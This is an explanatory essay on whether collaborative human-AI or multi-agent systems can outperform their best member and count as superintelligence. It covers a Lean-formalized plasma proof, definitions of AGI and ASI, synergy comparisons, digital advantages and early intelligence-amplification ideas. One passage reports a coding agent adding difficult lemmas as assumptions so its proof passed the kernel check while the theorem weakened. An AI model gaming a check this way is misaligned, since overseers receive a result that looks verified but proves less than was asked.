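# Can a human-machine or multi-component system be more intelligent than its best component, and would that amount to superintelligence?

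## What is being claimed, and what would count as exceeding the best component

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans in virtually all domains. Writers on the subject often picture it as a single machine built to be superhuman. A person working with computer programs also forms a problem-solving system, as does a large group of AI programs that divide up work, and either system may solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Whether such a system is more intelligent than its best member and whether it could amount to a superintelligence are separate questions, and the answer to each depends on what the system is compared with.

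### A proof with several contributors

An example from mathematical physics is *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026), which describes how one mathematician and several AI programs proved a new theorem about charged plasma and had a computer check every step. The theorem is that, under certain smoothness conditions, a plasma that has stopped changing has the same bell-shaped spread of particle velocities everywhere, no electric field and a constant magnetic field.

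The work began with a question to Gemini DeepThink, a reasoning model from Google DeepMind. Over five turns of dialogue, the model wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Ilin checked it by hand and found that it needed no mathematical corrections. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, then translated the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a small program, the kernel, can verify each step. Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, worked on individual lemmas. It proved 111 of 220 submissions and disproved 28, which exposed false conjectures early. The kernel accepted the finished proof, which was more than 10,000 lines long. Ilin wrote none of them and spent about 50 hours over ten days supervising.

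The contributors made up for one another's weaknesses. When Claude Code met a difficult lemma, it tended to add the lemma to the theorem's assumptions. The code still passed the kernel's check, but the theorem became weaker. By March 4 the theorem had 42 assumptions, and Ilin intervened repeatedly to reduce them to 12. Ilin and the programs missed an error in the formal statement, which required certain functions to be analytic (equal to their own power series) when Ilin had meant only to require smoothness. Sébastien Gouëzel, a maintainer of Lean's mathematical library, spotted the error as soon as Ilin announced the result.

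None of these contributors produced the checked proof alone, so one could say that the group was more intelligent than any of its members. Nobody tested this, for instance by giving Claude Code the whole job. The claim can only concern the machine-checked version, because Gemini found the informal proof by itself. Ilin also lists other systems that had already gone from a problem statement to a Lean proof without human guidance, though typically for shorter arguments. There is no obvious scale for ranking the contributors, since the kernel never proposes an idea but is far better than the others at catching an invalid step.

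A much larger result followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it the day after its release. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). By his account, the model was the strongest contributor by the end, but it is unclear how far it would have got without him.

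### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term this way, with the median human as the standard. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, instead calls average human performance "weak" AGI and reserves "full" AGI for a system at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks.

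Definitions of superintelligence differ chiefly over whom the machine must outdo. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compares it with individuals, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on, so an ensemble of networked computers would qualify. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community for two reasons: they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A more versatile collective could overcome the second objection, but better performance would not answer the first, because it concerns what kind of thing a collective is.

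Bostrom later included collectives in his account of superintelligence. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, his 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. The book's general definition covers intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds". Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of the idea, notes that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague.

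Other definitions compare the system with a group of humans from the start. *Keep the Future Human* requires a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise. Genewein and colleagues are more specific. Their ASI reliably outperforms, on virtually all tasks, a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It also finishes perhaps ten or more times faster. The group's result is the best it could achieve by any means, whether through its most capable member or a team of the ideal size.

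The restriction to 2010 technology keeps the standard from rising as people's tools improve. If any tools were allowed, people could in principle build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so no machine would ever count as superhuman. The high bar also makes it unnecessary to decide what counts as one system, a question that arises because a single ASI might consist of millions of running copies.

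Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They set it aside for two reasons. First, the bar would be higher, potentially much higher, because people might keep amplifying their own abilities with AI long after machines had passed the 2010 test. Second, the definition could be misunderstood to mean that people would no longer be needed. Even if they could add no cognitive work, people would still be needed to use the system for results that humans find worthwhile.

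The obsolescence test is nonetheless the definition most relevant to human-machine systems. A machine is not superintelligent by this definition if adding people still improves its results, however good the combined results are.

Most of these definitions measure intelligence by performance. Genewein and colleagues take their formal version from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of those colleagues, who define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Nobody can calculate that score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide. Still, the definition applies equally to one machine and to a group. Either is more intelligent if it performs better on average over a very broad range of tasks, of which a mathematics test samples a small part.

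### Components and composites

The output of a composite system depends on several interacting components, each of which could attempt the task alone or do part of it. A component may be a person, an AI model or an ordinary program. A human-machine system, such as Ilin's project, includes at least one person and one computer program. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or share work.

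How to divide a system into components is partly a matter of choice, and the choice affects whether the system exceeds its best component. Claude Code is a language model together with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. If the model and the tools count as separate components, Claude Code already exceeds the best of them, since the model would be worse at programming if it could not run its own code. A larger system that includes Claude Code as a single component would have to outperform Claude Code, which is harder than outperforming the model alone. Every useful neural network outperforms each of its artificial neurons, but that does not make it superintelligent. The comparison is informative only if at least one component could make a serious attempt at the whole task.

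### Weak and strong emergence

People often describe the abilities of a group as emergent. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) separates two meanings of the word. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if the truths about it are merely unexpected given the principles of the lower level. His example is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to simple rules. Patterns such as gliders, which travel across the grid, may surprise someone who knows only the rules, but anyone can derive them by applying the rules step by step.

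In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) describes weak emergence as an "innocent form of emergence", in which a property can be derived from the facts about the parts, but only by simulating them. This definition does not depend on whether anyone finds the property surprising.

The claim that a composite can be more intelligent than its best component does not require strong emergence. Suppose a team of AI programs answers 76 questions out of 100 correctly and its best member answers 70. The difference follows from what each program computes, the messages they exchange and the rule by which they settle on an answer, so a full simulation of the team would reproduce it. In Chalmers's view, strong emergence relative to physics would require new fundamental laws of nature, which are not needed to explain six extra correct answers. The gain need not even be surprising, since we can predict with simple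 arithmetic that some combinations will outperform their members.

The weak kind is also common. Chalmers observes that wholes with properties that none of their parts have are everywhere, including file cabinets and decks of cards. It is therefore unremarkable in itself that a team has some ability its members lack. What matters is how large the gain is and what resources it takes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which shows itself in using those capabilities to solve problems faster and with fewer resources. By that standard, a team that solves a few more problems with ten times the computation has gained capability, but not obviously intelligence.

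### Five comparisons

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) applies two terms from research on human groups to teams of language models. A team shows weak synergy if it does better than its members do on average, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member. The paper also counts matching the best member as strong synergy. A composite can be judged by three further comparisons, and an invented example shows how their results can differ.

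A person and two AI models each answer the same 100 problems alone. The person gets 50 right, one model 60 and the other 70. At least one of the three is right on 88 of the problems. They then discuss the problems and get 76 right with their joint answers.

| Comparison | Score to beat | Does the composite's 76 beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average component | 60 | Yes |
| Best component overall | 70 | Yes |
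| Best component with an equal budget | 79 | No |
| Oracle bound | 88 | No |
| Large human organization | 97 | No |

Beating the average is the easiest of these. If the three had handed in the stronger model's answers every time, they would have scored 70 and shown weak synergy, even though working together added nothing.

The best component overall is the member with the highest total score, here the model with 70. Pappu and colleagues compare the team with it using a relative synergy gap, which is the best member's score minus the team's score, divided by the best member's score. In the example this is (70 − 76) / 70, or about −9%. The gap is zero when the team matches its best member and positive when it falls short.

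The oracle bound is the score a composite would get if it picked a right answer whenever any component had one. Pappu and colleagues call it "At Least One Correct". It can be well above the best component's score because weaker components sometimes succeed where the strongest fails. In the example, the person or the weaker model solved 18 problems that the stronger model missed, and the joint answers achieved a third of that potential gain.

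A system can exceed the oracle bound if its members build on each other's work to solve problems that none of them solved alone, but not if it only chooses among their answers. Claiming that no contributor could have produced Ilin's proof alone amounts to claiming that the group exceeded this bound on a test with a single problem. Such a result would be good evidence that the interaction contributed something, provided that each member had a fair chance to solve the problem alone.

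An equal-budget comparison provides that chance. Three contributors and a discussion use more computation than one model answering once. If the stronger model could use as much computation as the whole team, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts, it might also reach 79, as in the table. The team's lead over the model's original 70 would then reflect the extra computation and would be weak evidence that collaboration helped. This test is harder to apply to human-machine systems because there is no fixed way to convert human effort into computation. Ilin's project took about 50 hours of a mathematician's time, plus use of Claude that Ilin values at roughly $6,300 at pay-per-use prices. To give Claude Code alone the same budget, an experimenter would have to decide how much computation to treat as equivalent to those 50 hours.

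Only the comparison with a large human organization bears directly on ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it. Their definition covers virtually all domains, so outperforming such an organization on one test would be far from enough. This comparison is also independent of strong synergy. Two novice chess players who consult each other may play better than either does alone and still lose to any strong club player. Conversely, a model that already outperformed every human organization could be part of a team that did worse than the model alone but still better than every human organization.

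### Two arguments for superintelligence

There are two arguments that superintelligence may not require anyone to design a single superhuman mind. The first is that a machine with human-level general ability would immediately be superhuman, because it would keep the speed, memory and ease of copying that computers already have. The second is that a system of people and computers, or of many AI programs, could be more intelligent than any of its components, and so could become superintelligent even if none of them did.

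## The argument that human-level AI would already be superhuman

The argument from retained advantages implies that AI will never be merely human-level, because the first AGI will already have overtaken us. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines already surpass people in some respects, such as speed, memory and ease of copying.
2. An AGI would also have the abilities that machines now lack, at about the human level.
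3. Gaining those abilities would not cost a machine its existing advantages.
4. Therefore, an AGI would surpass people overall.

Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They write that, since current models are superhuman in many respects, "the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks". But they do not call such a system an ASI, and most objections to the argument concern the difference between being superhuman on many tasks and being superintelligent.

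### Early versions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is perhaps as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers expects AI+ to follow soon after AI because of the method people will use to create AI, not because of retained advantages. He argues that this method will probably be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. For example, if machine learning produces an AI, researchers can refine the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

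Chalmers uses brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, as his example of a method that may not be extendible. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent. An emulated brain would combine human ability with a computer's speed and ease of copying, but Chalmers holds that emulation alone would not produce AI+. He assumes that "increases in speed with no other relevant changes" do not make a system more intelligent.

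Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives a fuller version of the argument from retained advantages. He supposes that some minimum hardware would give a digital mind the processing power and memory of a human brain, and he calls anything beyond that minimum "a hardware advantage in favor of the digital mind". He adds that digital minds might rewrite their own algorithms, cooperate perfectly with their copies and avoid some human biases. Sotala compares minds by their "optimization power", or general ability to achieve their goals, which depends on resources and allies as well as intelligence. Speed can therefore give a machine an advantage in his sense even if, like Chalmers, one refuses to call speed intelligence. Sotala leaves open how far machines could realize these advantages, since most depend on better hardware or on minds that are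 easy to modify. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies examines his evidence and calls the general claim the "Decisive Advantage Thesis".

According to AI Myths' web page *Superintelligence is coming soon*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways a superintelligence could outperform human minds: superior speed, a large collective of smaller intelligences, or "a much higher quality of intelligence". The advantages a human-level AI would retain as a machine lead most directly to speed and collective superintelligence, because a computer can run a program faster or run many copies of it. They do not by themselves make any single idea better. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the book, quotes a definition in which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".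 By that definition, a fast mind is superintelligent only if its speed greatly improves its performance in almost every domain.

### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. These could give an AGI an edge over a person even if the two would do equally well with the same information and amount of thought.

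The AGI's input and output speed would give it more information. Current language models can take in several books in seconds. Even if the person and the AGI were equally good at judging evidence, the AGI would give better answers to questions that depend on thousands of documents, because the person could read only a few of them.

Faster internal processing would let a human-level AI do more thinking in the same time. A computer can work through a chain of steps faster than a person or pursue several chains at once. Sotala notes that even a 10% difference in speed amounts to more than an extra month of thinking each year, enough to beat an otherwise equal competitor. At 1,000 times human speed, ten years of thinking would take less than four days.

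A larger working memory would let the AGI consider more things at once. For instance, it might notice that two distant parts of a long program contradict each other, while an equally skilled programmer would have forgotten one before reaching the other. Sotala suggests that extra parallel processing could also make a mind more intelligent, since brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among humans and across species. That is weak evidence about machines, because larger brains may differ from smaller ones in other ways.

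The fourth advantage is substrate independence, which means the same program can run on any computer that is powerful enough. An AGI could move to faster hardware when it became available, whereas a person cannot move to a faster brain. Operators could also pause the AGI for years and resume it where it stopped.

With lossless copying, training one expert would be enough to have thousands. Sotala points out that raising a person who can do productive work usually takes two or three decades. A copy of a trained AGI would have the original's memories as well as its code, and would be ready as soon as hardware was available. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chip research, where keeping up the historical rate of progress takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that a company could multiply its artificial researchers by a similar factor within hours by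 reassigning computers, or within weeks by installing new ones.

The last advantage is that copies can share experience. If 1,000 copies each tried a different approach to a problem, they could exchange complete records of what happened. Identical copies could even pool the numerical adjustments by which a neural network learns. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent may not be able to learn to make good decisions from records of another agent's decisions alone.

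### Whether an AGI would keep these advantages

The premise that an AGI would keep a computer's strengths has had critics for decades. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, objects to the assumption that a machine could gain general intelligence "while seamlessly retaining the speed, precision and programmability of a computer". She thinks many supposed defects of human thought, including emotions and irrational biases, may be inseparable from general intelligence, though she admits she cannot prove this.

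Mitchell also cites Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* whether a thinking computer could add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Human neurons perform elaborate calculations, but people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. An intelligent program might likewise have no access to the fast arithmetic of the circuits it runs on.

This objection applies to arithmetic and to self-modification, which would require a program to understand its own workings. It is weaker against copying and speed, because someone can copy a program or move it to a faster computer even if the program has no access to its own circuits. An AGI that was poor at arithmetic could also use a calculator, much as Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI to pass subtasks to specialized programs. But people can use calculators too, so this would not restore the AGI's advantage over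 them in arithmetic.

An AGI might also have to give up one advantage to gain an ability. A model that reasons at length before answering is slower than one that answers at once, and running many copies of it costs more. Vernor Vinge mentioned an extreme case in a 1993 essay, reproduced as The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought it possible, though far-fetched, that people could build a human equivalent on weak hardware if they accepted that it would be "literally slow". Running more copies and running each copy faster also require the same computers, so a data center that can run 1,000 copies at human speed cannot also make each of them 1,000 times faster.

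The usual reply is that computing costs fall. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An AGI that was slow and expensive at first would not stay that way for long if the trend continued. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that the first AGI might not be superhuman, and that AGI might gain its advantages some years after it reaches general ability.

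A machine's advantages might also prevent it from becoming general. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. They have to compress what they know and guess at what others mean. A machine that could exchange huge amounts of data might never need such models, and so might not learn to form them. Training on human text seems to give AI systems at least some human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

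### From some advantages to overall superiority

Even if an AGI kept every advantage, it might be superhuman at only some tasks and equal to people at the rest, so the conclusion would need more support. It could even be worse than people at some tasks, because the usual definition of AGI, as given by Genewein and colleagues, only requires it to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human is also a low standard in specialized fields. *Keep the Future Human* criticizes the phrase "human-level AI" partly because it does not specify which humans or which capabilities.

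The inference from human-level to superhuman is valid if intelligence is average performance, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. A system that is better than people at some tasks and worse at none has a higher average. But so would a machine that was slightly better at arithmetic and matched people at everything else. The average must be much higher than people's to count as superintelligence.

A better reply is that speed and memory help with almost any task, whereas arithmetic is only one task. Most people write a better report in a month than in an hour. If an AGI could fit a month of thought into an hour, it might write a better report in that hour than equally able people could, and the same would hold for planning, programming and research. The strength of this reply depends on how much further thought improves results.

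For some problems, making more attempts greatly improves the chance of success. Suppose an AGI has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and it can recognize a correct solution. With 500 attempts, its chance of success is more than 99%. If it has no chance on any single attempt, more attempts do not help. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. They also find that the performance of today's models plateaus fairly quickly as they use more computation for a single answer.

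Uncertainty can be another limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes an argument by Lawrence that small uncertainties in a prediction accumulate as one looks further ahead, and that beyond some point they dominate, so more computing power does not help. A faster mind with the same measurements might therefore be little better at forecasting distant events.

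Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to rapid growth in intelligence. Still, he argues that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. These increases would probably help most where an AGI can check its own answers, as in formal mathematics, and least where progress depends on information that nobody has collected.

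### Steps that cannot be hurried

Much useful work includes waiting. Cells take time to grow and factories take time to build things, however fast the scientists and engineers think. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that Sotala applies to digital minds, shows how such delays limit the benefit of speed. If a fraction *f* of a job runs *n* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

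1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. If the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, it takes a little over three days. The experiments still take a year, so the whole project is only about 9.9 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would be only ten times faster.

| Share of the job that runs 1,000 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job | Upper limit at any speed |
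|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI must finish a job perhaps ten times faster than the human experts. An AGI that thought 1,000 times faster than the experts and had no other advantage could do this only on jobs where thinking takes up more than about 90% of the time.

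The same calculation weakens the idea of a "speed explosion", which Chalmers traces to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the new computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. But if each generation took at least three months to manufacture, no interval could be shorter than that, and growth would be only exponential from then on.

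Sotala mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more processors tend to tackle larger problems. The ten-year project could keep its original schedule and use the nine years for 9,000 years' worth of thought. The extra thought would be valuable if it led to better experiments, or to simulations that replaced some of them. Many copies could also run experiments in parallel. But Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate novel organisms or complex weather precisely over long periods, so some results would still take time. Proving theorems and writing software involve much less waiting, so speed should matter more there than in biology.

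### People with tools

So far we have compared machines with an unaided person, but people already use computers for arithmetic, storage and search, which gives them many of the strengths in the first premise. As these tools improve, a machine must perform better to count as superhuman.

Genewein and colleagues deal with this by limiting their human experts to 2010 technology. Chalmers fixes the standard at the human level of his day and treats people with technological extensions to their minds as artificial systems. By his rule, a sufficiently capable person with a computer would count as AI+. Fixing the standard makes the comparison definite, but a machine that passed that standard might still be worse than people with current tools.

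Genewein and colleagues also reply that faster computers help people less than they help AIs. A person with a better computer can process more data but still reads and thinks at the same speed. By Amdahl's law, if a person has to do 10% of a job at human speed, no tool can make the whole job more than ten times faster. An equally able AGI would not have that limit. But this shows only that the AGI would be faster. A person who knew something the AGI did not could still improve the result.

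### The abstraction barrier

A deeper objection is that such machines might only ever surpass us in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier" and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mostly from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts. They may be excellent at combining those concepts but unable to discover new ones in raw data, the way people discovered the concept of force.

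Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, that computing with symbols is a "mapmaker-dependent description" of a physical process. A voltage in a chip, for example, counts as a one or a zero only because somebody has divided the possible voltages into those two groups. The paper holds that only an agent with experiences can make such divisions. Lerchner infers from this that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts.

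One can accept the account of symbols and reject the inference. A program might make better predictions by grouping measurements in a way no person had thought of, whether or not the grouping meant anything to the program. Chalmers avoids such disputes by measuring intelligence only by behavior, so a useful new concept would count toward a machine's intelligence even if the machine had no experiences.

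The concern about training data does not depend on consciousness. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could arrive at general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. That seems right, but a typical person from the same period could not have done so either. As they point out, forming our present concepts took a society-wide effort over millennia. This limit would therefore not stop a machine from reaching median human level, though it might stop an individual machine from going much further.

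The evidence for the barrier is limited. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) reports tests in which neural networks had to classify images by a global property that local details did not reliably reveal. Accuracy was high for small images but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, once the images passed a critical size. The paper presents this as support for the abstraction barrier. But learning a distinction that researchers have already chosen is a different task from inventing a concept. The results also do not show that other training methods or larger systems would fail.

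According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), what may be missing is the most important kind of abstraction, which creates new basic units instead of combining existing ideas. The paper cites Zahavy's argument that language models struggle with leaps such as the one from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity.

AI systems have since proved important theorems, which might seem to refute the hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Another result on their list is a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an external force, can become infinite in finite time. They classify such work using the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing conceptual space, and creating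 a new space. They place automated theorem proving mostly in the first two levels. The third, which they call transformative creativity, may be the hallmark of ASI.

The proofs show that models can go beyond what people know, but they are weaker evidence that models can form new concepts, because people had already formulated the problems in existing terms. A proof may contain a new concept, but the truth of the theorem does not show whether it does. *Beyond Fixed Representations* describes a good abstraction as one that shortens the joint description of many observations or solutions, which suggests a way to look for new concepts. If an AI invented a definition that made many other proofs shorter, that would be good evidence against the barrier in mathematics. It would still leave open whether a machine could find new concepts in raw measurements of the physical world.

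Even if the barrier is real, it does not refute the argument from retained advantages, which requires only superhuman performance. A machine that proves theorems nobody else could prove is superhuman at mathematics, even if it does so by combining human concepts very quickly. The barrier matters more for the strongest definitions of ASI, which cover problems that may require new concepts.

### Millions of copies

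Genewein and colleagues think that scale could make up for the limits of individual machines. They imagine millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to ASI. They estimate that better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. After a decade at that rate, ten billion AI instances could run for every one that can run today.

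If the human group in their definition of ASI had 20,000 experts, it would do 200,000 person-years of work in its ten years. 2,000 copies of a human-level AI, each running at 100 times human speed, could do roughly the same amount in one year.

The quality of the work is harder to match. A million people who cannot follow a proof are no better at checking it than one such person, and copies of an AGI with median ability might have the same problem. The AGI might overcome this by learning. At 100 times human speed, ten years of study would take about five weeks, provided that it did not require slow practice in the physical world. Only one copy would need to study each subject, because the resulting specialist could then be copied. But many people would not become first-rate mathematicians even with unlimited time, so the argument depends on whether human-level ability includes the ability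 to become an expert. Current models are also still weak at continual learning, according to Genewein and colleagues.

If this training worked, the resulting system would have broader expertise than any person, since nobody is an expert in every field. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matched but did not exceed experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence between their AGI and ASI. To go further, the copies would have to work well as a group. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question which problems such groups can solve and how best to organize them.

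### What the argument establishes under each definition

Under Chalmers's definitions, speed alone does not add to intelligence, so an AGI that was only faster would not count even as AI+. Greater memory might make it more intelligent, but it would have to surpass the most intelligent human to count as AI+, and by much more to count as AI++. Chalmers's own argument relies on improving the methods that produced the AGI.

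Bostrom's definitions are more favorable to this argument because they allow a system to be superintelligent through its speed or the number of minds in it. An AGI at the level of the best experts could plausibly qualify if it were much faster than they are and its speed improved results in nearly every field. The argument falls short for an AGI at the median human level unless speed and study can turn ordinary ability into expertise.

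*Keep the Future Human* describes superintelligence largely in terms of advantages that AI would keep over people after reaching human level. Such systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold far more information at once and form larger, more effective groups. The essay's "full" AGI starts at expert level, so it is closer to superintelligence than an AGI that only matches the median person. But the essay requires superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise, so the machines would have to turn these advantages into better joint results.

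The definition that Genewein and colleagues adopt is even more demanding. Copies of an AGI could supply the necessary hours of work, but they would also need expert-level skill and good coordination in virtually every domain. To finish in a tenth of the time, they would have to avoid most of the waiting that slows human projects. The argument makes this kind of ASI more plausible, but it doesn't show that the first AGI would meet the definition.

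A fast AGI with median ability in some field would fail the "human obsolescence" test if experts in that field could still improve its results. Advantages such as speed would therefore not be enough to pass the test unless the AGI also matched the best people wherever their knowledge could make a difference.

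## The argument that the whole system is the intelligent thing

The second argument is that intelligence belongs to the whole system of people, tools and methods. To multiply two large numbers, for example, most people need paper, a method they learned at school and a notation that took centuries to develop. If so, improving the tools, the methods or the way the parts work together can make the system more intelligent, and it could become superhuman even if no single brain or program did.

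### Amplifiers and partnerships

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. He argued in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) that people of average ability could build machines to solve problems beyond the human intellect. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200, so he thought it was futile to wait for someone brilliant enough. He compared such waiting to the Romans breeding stronger slaves when they needed a steam engine. A workman in 1956 might control a thousand horsepower with muscles that supplied a tenth of a horsepower, and Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

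For Ashby, solving a problem meant selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Producing candidates is easy, and the hard part is rejecting the wrong ones. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimeter of air spell out the equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1, in a suitable code, more than 100,000 times a second. A child who learns mathematics becomes selective, and so writes down fewer equations than one who doodles.

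Critics said that a machine could select only what its designer had made it select. Ashby replied that selection can happen in two stages. Someone who decides to call a plumber named Green rather than one named Brown makes a one-bit selection between two options. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer could specify what a solution must achieve, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and leave a machine to try arrangements until one worked. Ashby's Homeostat did this on a small scale. Whenever its four needles left their central positions, it tried new settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until the needles were stable again.

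Bits measure how many options a selector rules out, which may have little to do with how hard the task is. Finding a name in a long alphabetical directory is easy, but random search soon becomes hopeless as the number of options grows. Ashby's equation has 13 symbols, each from a set of 50, so there are about 10²² possible strings. A machine that checked a million per second would need almost 400 million years to try them all. If it could check each symbol separately, it would need at most 650 trials. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding a good way to divide the problem.

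Ashby compared the machine with its designer. Even if a machine solves problems better than its designer and needs no further help, this does not show that the two together are better than the machine alone.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to depend on each other, like a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers would search, calculate and plot. In 1957 he recorded his own work and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure, and then learned what he needed from them in a few seconds.

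If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, Amdahl's law implies that Licklider would have finished six to seven times faster. Working with a computer might also have changed what he worked on. He admitted that he often chose problems based on whether the clerical work was feasible, not whether he was clever enough to solve them.

Licklider expected the partnership to perform much better than "man alone", which was the natural comparison in 1960, when computers could do little by themselves. But he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. Before that, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He suggested that the partnership might be useful for 15 years, or 10, or 500. His view implies that adding a person to the machine might eventually stop helping.

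Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) gave the clearest early statement that the intelligence belongs to the whole system. Engelbart studied what he called the H-LAM/T system, which is a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He argued that better tools would leave the person's native intelligence unchanged, and that the system "possesses the amplified intelligence".

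Engelbart imagined taking a computer apart level by level to explain how a system could have an ability that none of its parts has. A programmer could trace its behavior down to basic commands, and engineers could trace these to circuits and then to transistors, but they would never reach a part that contained the intelligence. He concluded that intelligence depends on organization, or "synergism", and that human intelligence arises from nerve cells in the same way. This is weak emergence, since each level follows from how the parts below it interact.

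Engelbart also tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower, less precise and more tiring. He suggested that if people had never had a better writing tool, they would have kept different records and attempted fewer long calculations and arguments, and society would have developed differently. A small improvement in a tool can also have large effects. A machine that copied passages from old drafts would make revision easier. It would then be practical to follow more complicated lines of thought, which would encourage new working methods.

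These examples show less than they seem to about whether a system can exceed its best component. A pencil cannot write an essay, so the person is the best component, and any tool that helps the person produces strong synergy. Engelbart's standard was an "unaided human", and a person with a modern AI system may easily exceed that standard while doing no better than the AI system alone.

### Networks, services and markets

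Earlier proposals had described one person at a desk, but in 1993 Vinge suggested that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. This was one of four ways he thought superhuman intelligence might arise. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building AI from nothing, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to engineer. He guessed, for example, that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test. But those tests are designed for people without computers, so a top score would be weak evidence of superintelligence.

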